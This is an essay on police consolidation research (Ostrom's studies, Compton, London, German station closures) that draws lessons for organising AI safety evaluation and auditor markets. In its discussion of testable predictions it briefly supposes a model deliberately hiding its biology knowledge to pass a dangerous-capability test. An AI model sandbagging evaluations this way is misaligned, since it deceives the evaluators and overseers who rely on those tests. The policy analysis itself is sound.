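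They also imagined two regions, one with a single government and the other with many tiny ones, and conjectured that both would end up with a mixture of large and small organisations. Over time, officials in the merged region would find they had to hand some jobs down to smaller units, while those in the divided region would set up larger bodies for shared problems. This depends on people being free to change the size of their organisations. A merged government whose leaders refuse to give up any work may stay merged for a long time.

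Elinor Ostrom (1974), in *Community, Public Services and Responsiveness*, had already sketched such a mixture for the police. Small departments would patrol neighbourhoods, while large ones would provide crime laboratories, narcotics units and some record-keeping for the same area. Contracts would link the two, and officers would have authority in each other's territory so that they could continue a pursuit across a boundary. Independent auditors would check a random sample of contacts between police and citizens to see whether officers had reported them accurately and treated people fairly. Ostrom expected the system to look chaotic from day to day, but warned against assuming that a complicated arrangement must be either inefficient or efficient.

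On the same pattern, a government institute would do the AI work that needs security clearances, and would keep a secure computing facility and a bank of unpublished test questions for others to use. Specialist firms would test for deception or examine a developer's internal practices. A much larger group would try to break the public product under a safe harbour. Many people on both sides of the debate could accept most of this division, but they would still disagree about who decides that a model is safe enough and who checks the private firms.

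### How a market of licensed auditors would work

The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an AI policy specialist, have the most developed answer to both questions. They call it a "regulatory market" and set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), building on a proposal they had made in 2019. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time of the earlier version and later co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in a scheme that lets developers choose their own regulator. It would work like this:

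1. The government decides what result it wants. It might say that no model on sale may give an untrained person real help in making a pathogen.
2. Private firms apply for a licence to regulate. Each has to convince a public agency that its methods will achieve that result.
3. The law obliges every large developer to hire one of the licensed firms. The developer can choose which, and can change later.
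4. The chosen firm writes the detailed rules, tests the model, inspects the developer's practices and orders changes where it finds problems.
5. The public agency checks the firms' results, and suspends or withdraws the licence of any firm that falls short.

In the Ostroms' terms, the government handles much of the provision and private firms do the production. England and Wales regulate lawyers in a roughly similar way, with a public Legal Services Board overseeing separate regulators for different branches of the profession. The Illinois audit law is a limited form of the third step.

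Hadfield and Clark expect firms to compete by finding cheaper and better ways to test. The final step keeps them from competing to be lenient, so the whole design depends on the public agency being able to see bad results. That is feasible for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count, but much harder for catastrophes. If a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of helping to cause a catastrophe, the most likely record after ten years is a clean one, and a careless auditor's record would look just like a careful auditor's.

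The agency would need something else to check, and Elinor Ostrom's random audits suggest an option. Suppose a private firm reports 200 test results on a model, and 10 of them are wrong. If a public institute repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random, it has about a two in three chance of finding at least one error. Repeating a second random 20 from the full 200 raises that chance to nearly nine in ten. The institute would do a tenth of the testing each time, and the firm could not know in advance which tests would be repeated. The arithmetic assumes that the institute gets each test right. The institute also needs access to the model, so the developer still has to admit a second body, and sampling can't reveal a danger that the firm did not test for.

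Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a looser version called "independent verification organisations", in which developers would volunteer for inspection and receive some legal protection in return. SB 813, a Californian bill of 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Finding volunteers is easier than getting a compulsory scheme passed into law. But a certificate that was too easy to get would let dangerous products out and weaken the legal claims of the people they hurt.

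In either version, a private firm that tells a developer to stop may lose the developer as a client. Rosenbacke and colleagues would first have each company publish the names of the people who can halt a model. A contract would later give an outsider that power, and a law would eventually make the arrangement binding. They compare this to banking supervision, which began by agreement among the banks before it became law. A licensed market could take the same route, but until the law took effect, a developer could refuse to renew the contract.

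### What would count against each position

The case for a few strong institutes would be weaker if a large institute's tests cost as much per model as a small evaluator's, or took longer without finding more. It would be weaker still if outsiders kept finding serious flaws in models that the institute had already passed. A large theft from an institute that held several companies' secrets would weaken the security argument, though one theft would be little evidence of how often to expect others.

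The case for many evaluators would be weaker if each new one mostly reported flaws that others had already found. It would also be weaker if nobody used the published results, just as Louisville's residents apparently made little use of the chance to compare their local governments. The most damaging evidence would be that developers gave the most work to the evaluators who found the fewest problems, though even that would count against letting developers choose their evaluators rather than against having many of them.

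The mixed position is harder to refute, which is partly a weakness. If a large body does well at some task and a small one does badly, supporters of the position can say that the task needed a large body. To make a testable prediction, they have to say beforehand which body should do which task. Someone who gives biology to one specialist and deception to another, for instance, assumes that the two dangers are separate. But a model that deliberately hid its knowledge of biology could pass the biology test, and the deception specialist might never ask it about viruses.

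The mixture would also be much less appealing if a single large organisation could vary its own work just as well. McGinnis notes that Lyons and Lowery also found some evidence that merged city governments could give different neighbourhoods different levels of service. A central AI institute with a biology team, a deception team and a budget for outside red-teamers might get most of the benefits of specialisation without the contracts, licences and repeat tests, but a single director would still decide which dangers were worth looking for.

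## What the police studies of the 1970s found

Elinor Ostrom and her students began with three small towns on the edge of Indianapolis. Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence each had between 12,000 and 16,000 residents and between 18 and 25 police officers. The neighbouring Indianapolis force had more than 1,100 officers and served nearly 500,000 people. People often talked about merging the town forces into the city's because they presumed the smaller forces were ineffective.

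### Three towns beside Indianapolis

The researchers compared each town with the city neighbourhood just across its boundary. All six areas were white and middle-class, with single-family houses, so wealth or housing was unlikely to explain any difference in policing. Interviewers asked residents about crimes they had suffered, their dealings with the police, and how good they thought their force was.

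Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks (1977) summarised the results in *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing*. The city force did not outperform the town forces on any measure. Residents of the city neighbourhoods were more often victims of crime, and the police helped them less often, took longer to arrive and did less to follow up. These residents were also less likely to rate police work as outstanding or to think that crime was steady or falling.

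The results on cost were less clear. The towns spent an average of $12.76 per resident on police. The city spent an average of $21.33 across its whole territory, but the researchers did not think this reflected its spending in these quiet neighbourhoods. They used a complicated formula to divide up the city's budget and estimated that it spent $10.72 per resident there. By that estimate, the towns paid 19 per cent more and got better service, which could be better or worse value, and Whitaker and colleagues called the finding on efficiency ambiguous. The comparison depends heavily on the formula, because the towns spent 40 per cent less than the city-wide average.

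The towns spent a larger share of their money on patrol, while the city spent more on detectives and supervisors. Later studies found the same difference, and the researchers thought it might explain their results, because officers who spend more time on patrol get to know the residents and their problems. They also suggested that less information gets lost in a force with fewer layers of management, and that people in a small town can more easily reach whoever makes the decisions, though all three explanations were guesses at this stage.

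### Grand Rapids, Nashville and Chicago

Other researchers repeated the comparison around Grand Rapids, Michigan, and Nashville, Tennessee, with very similar questionnaires. People served by smaller forces again reported less crime, more help and better follow-up, and thought better of their police. Police stopped residents at almost the same rate in each pair of areas, which counts against the explanation that small forces are better liked because they go easy on local people. The smaller forces also spent less per resident in Grand Rapids, but nobody examined costs in Nashville.

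Nashville had already merged its government with that of the surrounding county, though a few small towns kept their own police. Ostrom's *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform* describes how, in 1973, Bruce Rogers and McCurdy Lipsey compared one of these towns, Berry Hill, with Woodbine, a neighbouring area policed by the merged Metropolitan force. When they asked Woodbine residents which police were responsible for their neighbourhood, 15 per cent named Berry Hill's, alone or jointly. This surprised Rogers and Lipsey, so they rode along with Berry Hill officers and found that the officers routinely patrolled across the boundary. The officers sometimes answered calls there for the Metropolitan force, whose patrols all left the streets for roll call three times a day.

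The comparison used Woodbine to represent policing by the large force, but the small force provided some of Woodbine's service. The true difference between the two forces was therefore probably larger than the survey suggested. Berry Hill's taxpayers were also paying for some of Woodbine's patrols.

Chicago was the hardest test because the small forces there had so little money. Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two black villages with census populations of about 3,600 and 5,000, each spent about $40,000 a year on police. Phoenix had four full-time and 15 part-time officers, and East Chicago Heights had six full-time and five part-time. Part-timers earned $1.60 an hour, and the best officers often left for better-paid jobs in nearby towns. The Chicago force had more than 12,500 officers and one of the best training programmes in the country.

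Ostrom and Whitaker, in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, compared the villages with three black neighbourhoods in the city. In the villages, 75 per cent of people had not been victims of crime in the past year, almost the same as the 74 per cent in the city. However, 46 per cent of villagers thought their police treated everyone equally, against 18 per cent of city residents. Villagers were also less likely to stay at home for fear of crime. The city force was not clearly better on any measure of police service. Some comparisons rest on very few people, though. Only 30 villagers and 44 city residents reported how quickly the police had arrived.

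The villages and the neighbourhoods were also imperfectly matched. In the survey, 37 per cent of the villagers lived in public housing, while none of the city residents did. Ostrom and Whitaker thought that people in public housing tend to rate services lower, so this mismatch probably lowered the villages' ratings.

Ostrom and Whitaker estimated that Chicago spent $1.72 million on policing the three neighbourhoods, or about $573,000 each, which is 14 times a village's budget. They and their colleagues later restated this as 14 times as much per head, which would be right only if each neighbourhood had about as many residents as a village.

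The per-head figure looks too high. The villages spent about $9 per resident, so 14 times as much would be about $130, but Chicago's entire police budget of $191 million came to about $57 for each of the city's 3.4 million people. The city may have spent more than twice its average in poor, high-crime neighbourhoods, but if it spent only its average there, the ratio was about six to one. The villages' budgets also leave out the detective and laboratory work that the county sheriff did for them. Even so, residents reported no better results from Chicago's well-paid, well-trained force than from the two village forces, which could barely keep their cars running.

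### St. Louis and the mid-sized force

The first four studies compared small forces with large ones and provided little evidence about those in between. In 1972 the team therefore tried a more complex design in St. Louis, which Parks described in *Assessing the Influence of Organization on Performance*. The researchers chose residential neighbourhoods with similar housing and sorted them by wealth and by the size of the community. They interviewed more than 4,000 residents of 44 neighbourhoods and 712 officers from the 29 forces that worked there.

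Nine of the 44 neighbourhoods had forces with ten or fewer full-time officers, and 24 had forces with 11 to 76. The other 11 relied on the St. Louis County force, with 436 officers, or the city force, with about 2,200. For each measure, the researchers counted how many neighbourhoods in each group did better than the average for all 44.

The smallest forces did best on crime. Seven of their nine neighbourhoods (78 per cent) had fewer victims than average, compared with 42 to 45 per cent of the other neighbourhoods. The mid-sized forces helped more residents, and residents in more of their neighbourhoods rated them highly for speed and overall quality. The large forces did best on one measure, having the smallest share of residents who knew somebody the police had mistreated.

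For some measures, it isn't obvious whether a higher number is better. Mid-sized forces also stopped more people, which the researchers counted as better performance, but someone whom the police had stopped for no good reason would probably have counted it as worse.

Policing cost more per resident where forces were larger, although the ranges overlapped. It cost $7.20 to $20.56 in the neighbourhoods with the smallest forces, $12.18 to $36.87 in those with mid-sized forces, and $19.29 to $52.77 in those with large ones. The lowest cost in the large group was almost as high as the highest in the small group.

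Parks later found that the differences in ratings remained, but were small, after he allowed for the characteristics of each neighbourhood and resident. Residents had rated their own police on a five-step scale from "very poor" to "outstanding". On average, the two large forces were rated about a quarter of a step below the smallest forces, and mid-sized forces somewhat above the smallest. Force size and the other factors in his analysis together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in ratings.

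He also found that forces with few or no detectives responded somewhat worse to victims of crime than forces with a moderate number. The two large forces, which had the highest share of detectives, did no better than the forces with the fewest. This partly supports the reformers' view that a force can be too small to investigate well, but a force of a few dozen officers seems to have been large enough.

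The largest of the mid-sized forces had only 76 officers, so the St. Louis results are evidence against merging forces of 40 officers into one of 2,000, but not against mergers between forces as large as those in England.

### The reformers' own survey

The President's Commission, which had recommended so many mergers, paid for a 1966 national survey of crime victims and attitudes to the police. Neither the Commission nor the researchers it hired recorded the size of respondents' jurisdictions. Ostrom and Parks added that information, along with spending figures, and used the survey to test four of the reformers' claims. Two were that larger jurisdictions give better service and that they give the same service for less money. The other two were that metropolitan areas with fewer jurisdictions have these same advantages.

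The evidence did not support the claims about larger jurisdictions. Ostrom and Parks analyzed answers from about 2,000 people in 109 cities with more than 10,000 residents. People in larger cities felt less safe and thought their police were less honest. Larger cities also spent more per head, even among cities with similar service ratings. Ostrom called the relationships between size and ratings "consistent but weak". Ratings also seemed to peak at around 20,000 residents for suburbs and 100,000 for central cities.

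Ostrom and Parks's results for the number of jurisdictions depended on how they counted them. The number per 100,000 residents yielded evidence against the reformers, but the total number gave them some support, particularly for the claim that the same service costs less with fewer jurisdictions.

These counts can give opposite results because large metropolitan areas usually have more police forces in total but fewer per 100,000 people. For example, an area with three million residents and 60 forces has two per 100,000, while an area with 200,000 residents and ten forces has five. The first area is far more fragmented by total number of forces but much less fragmented relative to its population. The reformers had complained about the total, so this is evidence for them. But policing may cost more in very large metropolitan areas for other reasons, such as higher wages, which merging the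 forces would not remove.

The national survey covers many more places than the neighbourhood studies, but its comparisons are cruder. Large cities differ from small ones in poverty, crowding and much else, so their residents may feel less safe however well the police do their job. The survey is useful mainly because its findings on force size agree with those from the matched neighbourhoods.

### How 80 metropolitan areas divided the work

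The surveys measured how well police served residents but revealed little about how dozens of forces worked side by side. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker examined this in the Police Services Study. They sampled 80 metropolitan areas across every region of the country, from a list of 200 that each had fewer than 1.5 million residents and lay within a single state. In 1974 and 1975 they recorded who provided which police services in each area. The sample excluded the largest cities, including New York, Chicago and Los Angeles.

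Ostrom and colleagues counted 1,454 agencies that produced at least one direct service (patrol, traffic control or criminal investigation). Most had their own radio communications, but few produced the other auxiliary services themselves. Only 8 per cent did their own laboratory analysis, 11 per cent ran a jail for people awaiting trial, and 15 per cent trained their own recruits. Eighty-three crime laboratories served all 80 areas, and state governments ran nearly half of them. Small forces had mostly come to specialise in patrol and got other services from larger bodies.

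Most Americans in these areas did not depend on a tiny force. The smallest half of the patrol agencies employed 5 per cent of the full-time officers, while the largest fifth employed 80 per cent. Abolishing every force with ten or fewer officers would have changed policing very little across the metropolitan areas as a whole, but a good deal for residents of the small towns those forces served.

Ostrom and colleagues also looked for duplication. Where several agencies served the same area, they usually divided the work by time or place. Some small-town forces patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight, and the county sheriff took over for the night. State police often patrolled the motorways and left other roads to local forces. Detectives from different agencies more often planned their work together. After setting aside these arrangements, the researchers found very little duplication.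 About nine in ten patrol agencies also gave or received emergency help across their boundaries.

The study is good evidence that many separate bodies can divide up a job without a single authority telling them how. But the police forces mostly avoided doing the same work twice, so the study can't show whether a second AI evaluator would catch what the first one missed.

### Officers employed and officers on patrol

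To compare whole metropolitan areas, the researchers needed numbers for how divided each one was. They called the number of agencies that produce a given service in an area its multiplicity. Relative multiplicity is that number for every 100,000 residents. Dominance is the share of the population that gets the service from the largest producer. If *n* agencies patrol an area with *P* residents, and the largest of them serves *L* residents, then:

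- multiplicity = *n*
- relative multiplicity = 100,000 × *n* / *P*
- dominance = *L* / *P*

An area with 500,000 residents and 20 patrol forces has a multiplicity of 20 and a relative multiplicity of 4 per 100,000 residents. If the largest force serves 300,000 people, the area's dominance is 0.6. Each service needs its own figures, since an area with 20 patrol forces may have only one crime laboratory. Across the 80 areas, multiplicity for patrol ranged from 1 to 91, with a median of 13. The median relative multiplicity was 5.9, and in the median area the largest force served 51 per cent of the people.

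Parks split the areas in half by relative multiplicity and again by dominance. The most consolidated group had few forces for its population and one force that served most of the people. The 23 areas in this group employed an average of 9.5 officers for every officer on patrol at ten in the evening, while the other 57 employed about 7.1. The study's best-known figure comes from this comparison: the consolidated areas needed about one-third more officers to keep the same number on patrol at that hour.

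The pattern within single departments was similar. The figures below are for the median city or town force in each size group.

| Full-time officers in the force | Share assigned to patrol | Share on the street at 10 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 to 10 | 100% | 25% |
| 11 to 20 | 74% | 20% |
| 21 to 50 | 68% | 16% |
| 51 to 150 | 63% | 14% |
| More than 150 | 56% | 12% |

Large forces assigned a larger share of their officers to jobs other than patrol, and put a smaller share of their patrol officers on the street at any one time. Parks thought some of this came from real need. A city of 50,000 to 100,000 people had about six murders a year, too few to keep a homicide squad busy, while a very large city had plenty. But he also thought police chiefs used specialist posts to reward good patrol officers. Chiefs had few other ways to do so, because pay depended on rank and years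 of service. A specialist post offered regular daytime hours, prestige and often a little more money.

The comparison makes the smallest forces look better than they were. Keeping one officer on the street all week takes 168 hours, or just over four officers working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. A force of four with two officers out at ten in the evening could not have kept that up around the clock, and some forces that small stopped patrolling at midnight. But this can't explain the whole difference between metropolitan areas, because the tiny forces employed so few of the officers. The gap between a force of 30 and a force of 300 is also harder to explain this way.

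Some officers who are not on patrol are solving burglaries. A large force may also do work for itself that a small one gets from a state laboratory or a county jail, whose staff may not appear in the count of police officers. The one-third figure measures how many people it takes to put a patrol on the street, not how much total police work each area got for its money.

Patrol is an input, so it matters more whether residents benefited from it. In St. Louis, Parks found that people saw police cars more often and waited less for help where the force assigned more of its officers to patrol. This links how small forces used their staff to something residents care about. But people waited longer where the force had only one car on the street, which is a serious weakness of the smallest forces.

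An AI institute could face a similar problem as it grew. Its staff might spend more time on management, planning and government relations, and less on testing models. Anyone could check this by dividing its total staff by the number who run tests. A low ratio would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the tests were good.

### How far the comparisons can show cause

Nobody assigned people to police forces at random. The researchers matched neighbourhoods on traits they could measure, such as income, age, race and housing, but families choose where to live. People who moved to an independent town may have been more attached to their community, or more willing to watch each other's houses. They might then have suffered less crime, and thought better of their police, whichever force served them.

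Matching adjoining neighbourhoods reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In St. Louis, Parks tried to deal with it by collecting 18 facts about each neighbourhood and using six to represent the rest. Those six accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in victimisation rates between neighbourhoods, which leaves limited room for the police to have made a difference. Parks acknowledged that such adjustments may not fully correct for differences between places when the measurements contain errors.

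The number of interviews also makes the evidence look larger than it is. Thousands of residents took part, but the five matched studies included only six large forces: Indianapolis, Grand Rapids, Nashville, Chicago, the city of St. Louis and St. Louis County. If the researchers had interviewed another thousand people in Indianapolis, they would have learned more about that force, but not about large forces in general. The smaller forces did at least as well as the large ones in all five places, which is reassuring. But the same group of researchers carried out or inspired all five studies, using much the same methods, so a mistake in the design could have affected every one of them.

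The choice of neighbourhoods also limits the findings. The St. Louis team studied only residential areas, and left out the richest ones and most of those where few people owned their homes. Parks warned that the results did not show how to organise police in a city centre. The team studied the part of police work where local knowledge is most likely to help. The case for large forces would probably look stronger in a study of organised crime or a major riot.

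None of these studies followed the same place before and after its police force changed size, which would have been a better test of whether size was the cause. Later researchers had mergers to examine.

Even if size was the cause, a large force may not get the same results by copying what small ones do. Many American forces later took up community policing, in which officers work closely with neighbourhood residents. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System*, which draws on Ostrom's work, concludes from later research that these programmes have been generally ineffective and in many ways unsustainable. It attributes much of this to how different levels of government dealt with one another. The town of Speedway could replace its police chief, but a neighbourhood programme within a city force does not give residents that power.

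### Whether residents can judge their police

The other main objection was that the researchers had asked the wrong people. Brian Stipak argued in 1979 that most residents pay little attention to the police unless the service is very good or very bad. In Los Angeles County, he had found that crime rates, the share of crimes solved and police spending were poor predictors of residents' satisfaction. Researchers can't use satisfaction surveys to tell which force performs better if satisfaction doesn't follow performance.

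Ostrom's group replied that Stipak's figures covered whole jurisdictions, although service can vary greatly between neighbourhoods. Spending is also an input to policing, and crime depends on much besides the police. A resident who ignored these figures might still have judged the service on her own street well.

Critics also pointed to an experiment in Kansas City in the early 1970s. The police there increased routine patrols in some areas, removed them from others and left the rest alone, but residents' satisfaction and fear of crime hardly changed. Ostrom's group answered that police cars still came into the areas without patrols to respond to calls, so the real difference may have been small. Residents' answers did change in the expected direction when they were asked how often they saw officers. They failed to notice the change only when asked how much time the police spent patrolling.

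That answer supports the surveys but raises another problem, because the researchers had explained the success of small forces partly by their extra patrols. If residents did notice the change in patrols, it made little difference to how satisfied or safe they felt. The explanation may still be right, since an officer whom people know by name may matter more than another passing car, but the number of patrols alone does not seem to be enough.

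Researchers had also checked how well people remember their dealings with the police. In San Jose, victims who had reported crimes to the police mentioned 74 per cent of those crimes when interviewed. In a similar English study, victims mentioned 92 per cent. People remembered details less well. In Portland, Oregon, only about half of victims gave a response time within 15 minutes of the one in police records, which is a wide margin. People in small towns and large cities probably forget at similar rates, so the comparison between them may still be valid, unless people who were fond of their town also remembered its police as faster than they were.

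To test residents' judgement directly, Ostrom's group studied streets, which are easier to measure than policing. In 1974 they asked people about the roads and lighting near their homes and sent researchers to measure the same things. Residents were very accurate about potholes, cracks and kerbs, and their opinions of how rough a road was matched the physical measurements well.

Their broader defence was that they used more than satisfaction ratings. They asked people for their opinions, but also about specific experiences, such as whether they had been a victim and what the police did about it. Where they could, they added police and court records, interviews with officers and observation. Each source has its own errors, so agreement among them is more convincing than any one alone. Police records needed this check. Parks noted that the FBI's main crime figures used to leave out thefts under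 $50, and that police seemed inclined to value stolen goods at just below that limit.

This is a good defence of the St. Louis study, which drew on several sources. It is weaker for Indianapolis and Chicago, where the measures of service came from residents alone. One person's answers to ten questions are not independent measurements, because someone who likes living in Speedway may rate its police favourably on every question. The questions about residents' experiences are the most trustworthy, because loyalty alone is not enough to make someone forget a burglary.

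The public could not answer even those questions about evaluators of AI models. Residents can say whether the police came when they called, but users of an AI model have no way of knowing which dangers its evaluator failed to test for.

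## What later police mergers and closures showed

The police studies of the 1970s could not show what would have happened in Speedway if Indianapolis had taken over its policing. Since then, many towns have given up their own police, and some large forces have closed stations or redrawn their districts. Researchers have followed some of these places for years and compared them with similar places that made no change.

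### How to compare places before and after a change

*A Multi-Site Assessment of Police Consolidation* (Wilson, Chermak and colleagues, 2018) explains how comparing cities at a single moment can mislead. Some earlier researchers had found that American cities that buy their policing from another agency have less crime, solve more of it and spend less than cities with their own police. But these cities also tend to be richer and to have had less crime before contracting, so the contracts may have made no difference.

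Following the same city over time avoids this problem, but much else changes over the years. In 2020 the Romford Recorder, a local newspaper, looked at three London boroughs whose police commands had merged. Reported crime had risen by 20 per cent since 2015/16, and the share of domestic abuse cases with a "positive outcome" for the police had dropped from 36 to 14 per cent. But officer numbers had also fallen, and the newspaper did not compare the boroughs with an area that had not merged.

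A method called difference-in-differences combines the two approaches. Researchers measure the change in places that reorganised their police, then subtract the change over the same years in similar places that didn't:

effect = (after − before, where the police changed) − (after − before, where they did not)

Suppose burglaries in a city fall from 1,000 a year to 700 after it disbands its police force, while burglaries in similar cities fall from 1,000 to 900. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the change prevented 300 burglaries a year. The difference-in-differences estimate is 200, because it subtracts the 100 by which burglaries fell in the similar cities anyway.

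The two groups can start with different amounts of crime, but the comparison assumes that crime would have followed parallel trends in both if nothing had changed. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, and the assumption is more believable if they did. The comparison places must also be unaffected by the change, so the result can be wrong if burglars respond by moving to the next town.

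Finally, both groups have to keep counting crime in the same way. This is often the hardest condition to meet, because a new police organisation may record crime differently, and a change in recording would then look like a change in crime.

### Four changes that people call consolidation

Officials use the word for several quite different reforms:

- **Merging forces.** Two or more forces become one, under one chief. In a looser American version, called regionalisation, neighbouring municipalities set up a joint force.
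- **Merging commands.** One force combines some of its internal districts. It keeps the same chief and the same elected overseers.
- **Closing stations.** Officers move to another building but may go on patrolling the same streets.
- **Contracting.** A town gives up its own force and pays another agency to police it. The town still decides what to buy, so it keeps provision and hands over production.

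The American reformers mainly wanted to merge forces, as the Home Office does now, but most of the good later evidence is about the other three.

### Compton hires the sheriff

Compton, a city of 95,000 people in Los Angeles County, closed its police department in 2000 and then contracted with the county sheriff. Unlike the prosperous suburbs that usually buy their policing, Compton was poor. Gangs were responsible for much of its violent crime, and its police solved crimes at about half the rate of forces in cities of similar size.

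Before the contract, Compton paid $18.3 million for a department with 130 full-time officers. In the first year of the contract it paid $12.0 million for 170, so the cost per officer fell from about $141,000 to $71,000. The city also gained a crime laboratory, fingerprint processing and computer systems that gave patrol officers information about earlier calls and wanted suspects. The sheriff improved the police headquarters and took unsafe cars off the road.

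Wilson and colleagues compared Compton with other American cities of more than 75,000 people, using crime figures from 1985 to 2012. They first grouped the cities by how their crime rates had changed over time, so that they could compare Compton with cities that had a similar history. Burglary fell by 39 per cent relative to those cities. Violent crime showed no clear difference, and police spending stayed 25 to 34 per cent below its old level.

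The fall in burglary was large and it lasted, so luck is a poor explanation for it, even though testing seven kinds of serious crime could produce one apparent improvement by chance.

Compton's clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police count as solved, rose for every serious offence except homicide. This evidence is weaker because Wilson and colleagues compared Compton only with its own past. They found that the two agencies classified crimes consistently, but the sheriff's analysts thought the data had become more accurate under the contract. More accurate records could raise the clearance rate even if detectives solved no more crimes.

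A 1960s reformer could fairly claim Compton as a success, since a very large department replaced a much smaller one and did better for less money. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren could claim it too, because their favourite example was the same county selling policing to Lakewood. We can't tell from this case how much the sheriff's size mattered, because Compton also got 40 more officers and much better equipment. But it does show that a city can be better off without its own force if that force is bad enough.

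### What residents and officers thought

*The Effects of Police Contracting on Crime* (2018), the journal article on Compton, named the loss of local control as a primary concern about contracts, but concluded that a well-resourced agency with experience of contract policing could still maintain or improve the service. Residents' opinions were less encouraging.

Wilson and colleagues surveyed 853 people in four communities. Pontiac, Michigan, and Compton contracted with their county sheriffs for policing. York Area, Pennsylvania, had a regional force, and Lakes Area, Minnesota, had a force formed by merging those of two neighbouring towns. Lakes Area residents were the most likely to call their police effective and to trust them, and residents of Compton and Pontiac were the least likely.

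This doesn't show that contracts make people unhappy with their police. The survey took place only once, years after the changes, so Compton's residents may have thought even less of their old department. The communities also differed greatly in size, crime and wealth, any of which could affect opinions of the police. Response rates in the communities ranged from 16.5 to 25.2 per cent, and the people who replied may not be typical.

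The high score for Lakes Area doesn't support large forces either, because its merged force served 9,000 people, fewer than any of the three towns beside Indianapolis.

Police officers in the four communities mostly supported consolidation, though only 139 of them answered. Officers in York Area were more likely than the others to report that staffing and response times had worsened. Wilson and colleagues chose communities whose chiefs promised to help with the research, so they may have missed consolidations that went badly.

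### The 521 cities that disbanded their police

A 2022 article by the economist Richard Boylan covers far more places. According to Rice University's summary, *Rice U. research*, it compares 521 American cities that disbanded their police departments between 1972 and 2019 with similar cities that kept theirs. The cities that disbanded their departments each had between 1,000 and 200,000 residents, and many handed policing to the county sheriff.

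Recorded crime fell slightly, by 18 major crimes per 100,000 residents, in cities that disbanded their police and still sent figures to the FBI. But disbanding also made a city 48.5 per cent less likely to send any figures. For example, if 80 of every 100 such cities would have reported had they kept their police, only about 41 would report after disbanding.

The fall in crime is doubtful because some cities' figures are missing, and the cities that kept reporting may have been those where crime was falling anyway. Deputies who investigate crimes in a city without its own police may also record them under the county instead of the city. Boylan's results point to the second explanation, because reported crimes rose in the counties by as much as they fell in the cities.

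Boylan used homicide figures from the National Center for Health Statistics, which don't depend on whether a city reports to the FBI, and found no fall in the counties concerned. Traffic deaths didn't change either. This is reasonable evidence that disbanding had no large effect on deadly violence, although a change in one small city's homicides could easily go unnoticed in a county's total. The effect on burglary and other thefts is less certain.

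Deaths in encounters with the police fell by 3.9 per million residents. These include killings by officers and deaths from medical emergencies during an encounter. If this is a yearly rate, that is about one fewer death every five years in a city of 50,000, so a study of a few cities would probably have missed the decline.

Cities that outsourced their policing spent $70 less per resident each year, but Boylan also estimated that sheriffs would spend $90.80 more per resident if every municipality in a county did the same. Total spending would then rise by about $21 per resident, with no evidence of fewer homicides or traffic deaths. The city of Compton saved about $66 per resident in its first year of outsourcing, but the county as a whole may have saved less.

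### Whole forces that merged in Canada

Canada has more experience merging whole police forces, but few researchers have measured the results. According to Public Safety Canada's *A Literature Review on the Amalgamation of Police Services in Canada*, most reports on these mergers appeared after the decision to merge and tended to justify it.

Many police forces in Ontario merged in the mid-1990s, when the province reorganised its municipalities. Former senior officials told researchers for Public Safety Canada that supporters had promised savings that did not come, partly because the new forces had to buy equipment. These interviews show what insiders believed, and the officials may have had reasons to praise or blame the mergers, but people who helped carry out a merger have little reason to understate its savings.

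Public Safety Canada's *Amalgamation of Police Services Research Summary* offers the explanation that a merger may make some work cheaper, but that the new organisation's staff can spend the savings before taxpayers see them. It also reports evidence that forces serving about 22,000 to 50,000 people dealt with crime and costs better than much larger regional forces. That fits the results from St. Louis in the 1970s, where mid-sized forces did well on several measures, but it again compares different places.

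### London's 32 commands become 12

In 2017 and 2018, London's Metropolitan Police merged its 32 borough commands into 12. The Mayor of London (2018) blamed the change on government cuts and called it the only way to maintain frontline services as police numbers fell. The London Assembly's *Local policing in London* (2023) records that the merger was meant to help save £325 million.

Dominguez and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Restructuring a police force*, used the staggered timing of the borough mergers to compare places before and after the change. The mergers did not change the total number of officers, but they left fewer people in senior management and more in frontline roles.

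This doesn't contradict the 1970s research, in which the most consolidated metropolitan areas needed about a third more officers to keep the same number on patrol. London already had one very large force. Removing 20 local commands from it cuts a layer of management, but doesn't show what would happen if a dozen separate forces became one.

Calls to the police about crime and public safety also fell, especially in poorer areas. That would be good news if extra frontline officers had prevented crimes, but people may have stopped calling because they no longer expected anyone to come. Residents would also have less reason to call again if officers dealt with a problem properly the first time. Call handlers may also have begun to record the same calls under different headings.

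The fall in poorer areas fits more than one of these explanations. Police had more crime to prevent there, but residents may also have been quicker to lose faith in a distant command. Dominguez and Kirchmaier found no overall worsening in public opinion of the police, which is some evidence against a general loss of faith, though a citywide average could hide a decline in some neighbourhoods. To find out whether crime had fallen, researchers would need to ask residents what crimes they had experienced, including those they never reported.

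Dominguez and Kirchmaier's design is also better suited to measuring short-term effects, because once every London borough had merged, none was left for comparison. Baroness Casey, who later reviewed the force's standards and culture, concluded that the merger had damaged its accountability to local people, an effect that call records could not have shown.

### What happens when the station closes

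The German state of Baden-Württemberg had 579 local police stations in 2003, many with fewer than four officers. It closed more than a third of them over the next few years. Blesse and Diegmann (2022), in *The place-based effects of police stations on crime*, studied 166 municipalities that lost their only station. They matched each with a municipality elsewhere in the state that was similar in population density, age, wages, unemployment and other characteristics.

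The officers kept their jobs, moved to nearby stations and usually went on patrolling their old towns, so Blesse and Diegmann could nearly isolate the effect of closing the building itself.

Total theft did not change after the closures, but reported car theft rose by about 20 per cent and home burglary by about 13 per cent. For a typical municipality in the study, with about 8,000 residents, Blesse and Diegmann's estimates imply only about one extra car theft every two years and one or two extra burglaries a year. The increase in car theft shrank to about 6 per cent in a wider comparison without the matching, while the increase in burglary changed less.

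Police identified suspects in about the same share of cases as before, so Blesse and Diegmann concluded that thieves only thought they were less likely to be caught after the station closed. But Blesse and Diegmann had no patrol records, and officers told a local newspaper that they now spent only about half their time in their old towns, so a real loss of police presence may explain part of the increase.

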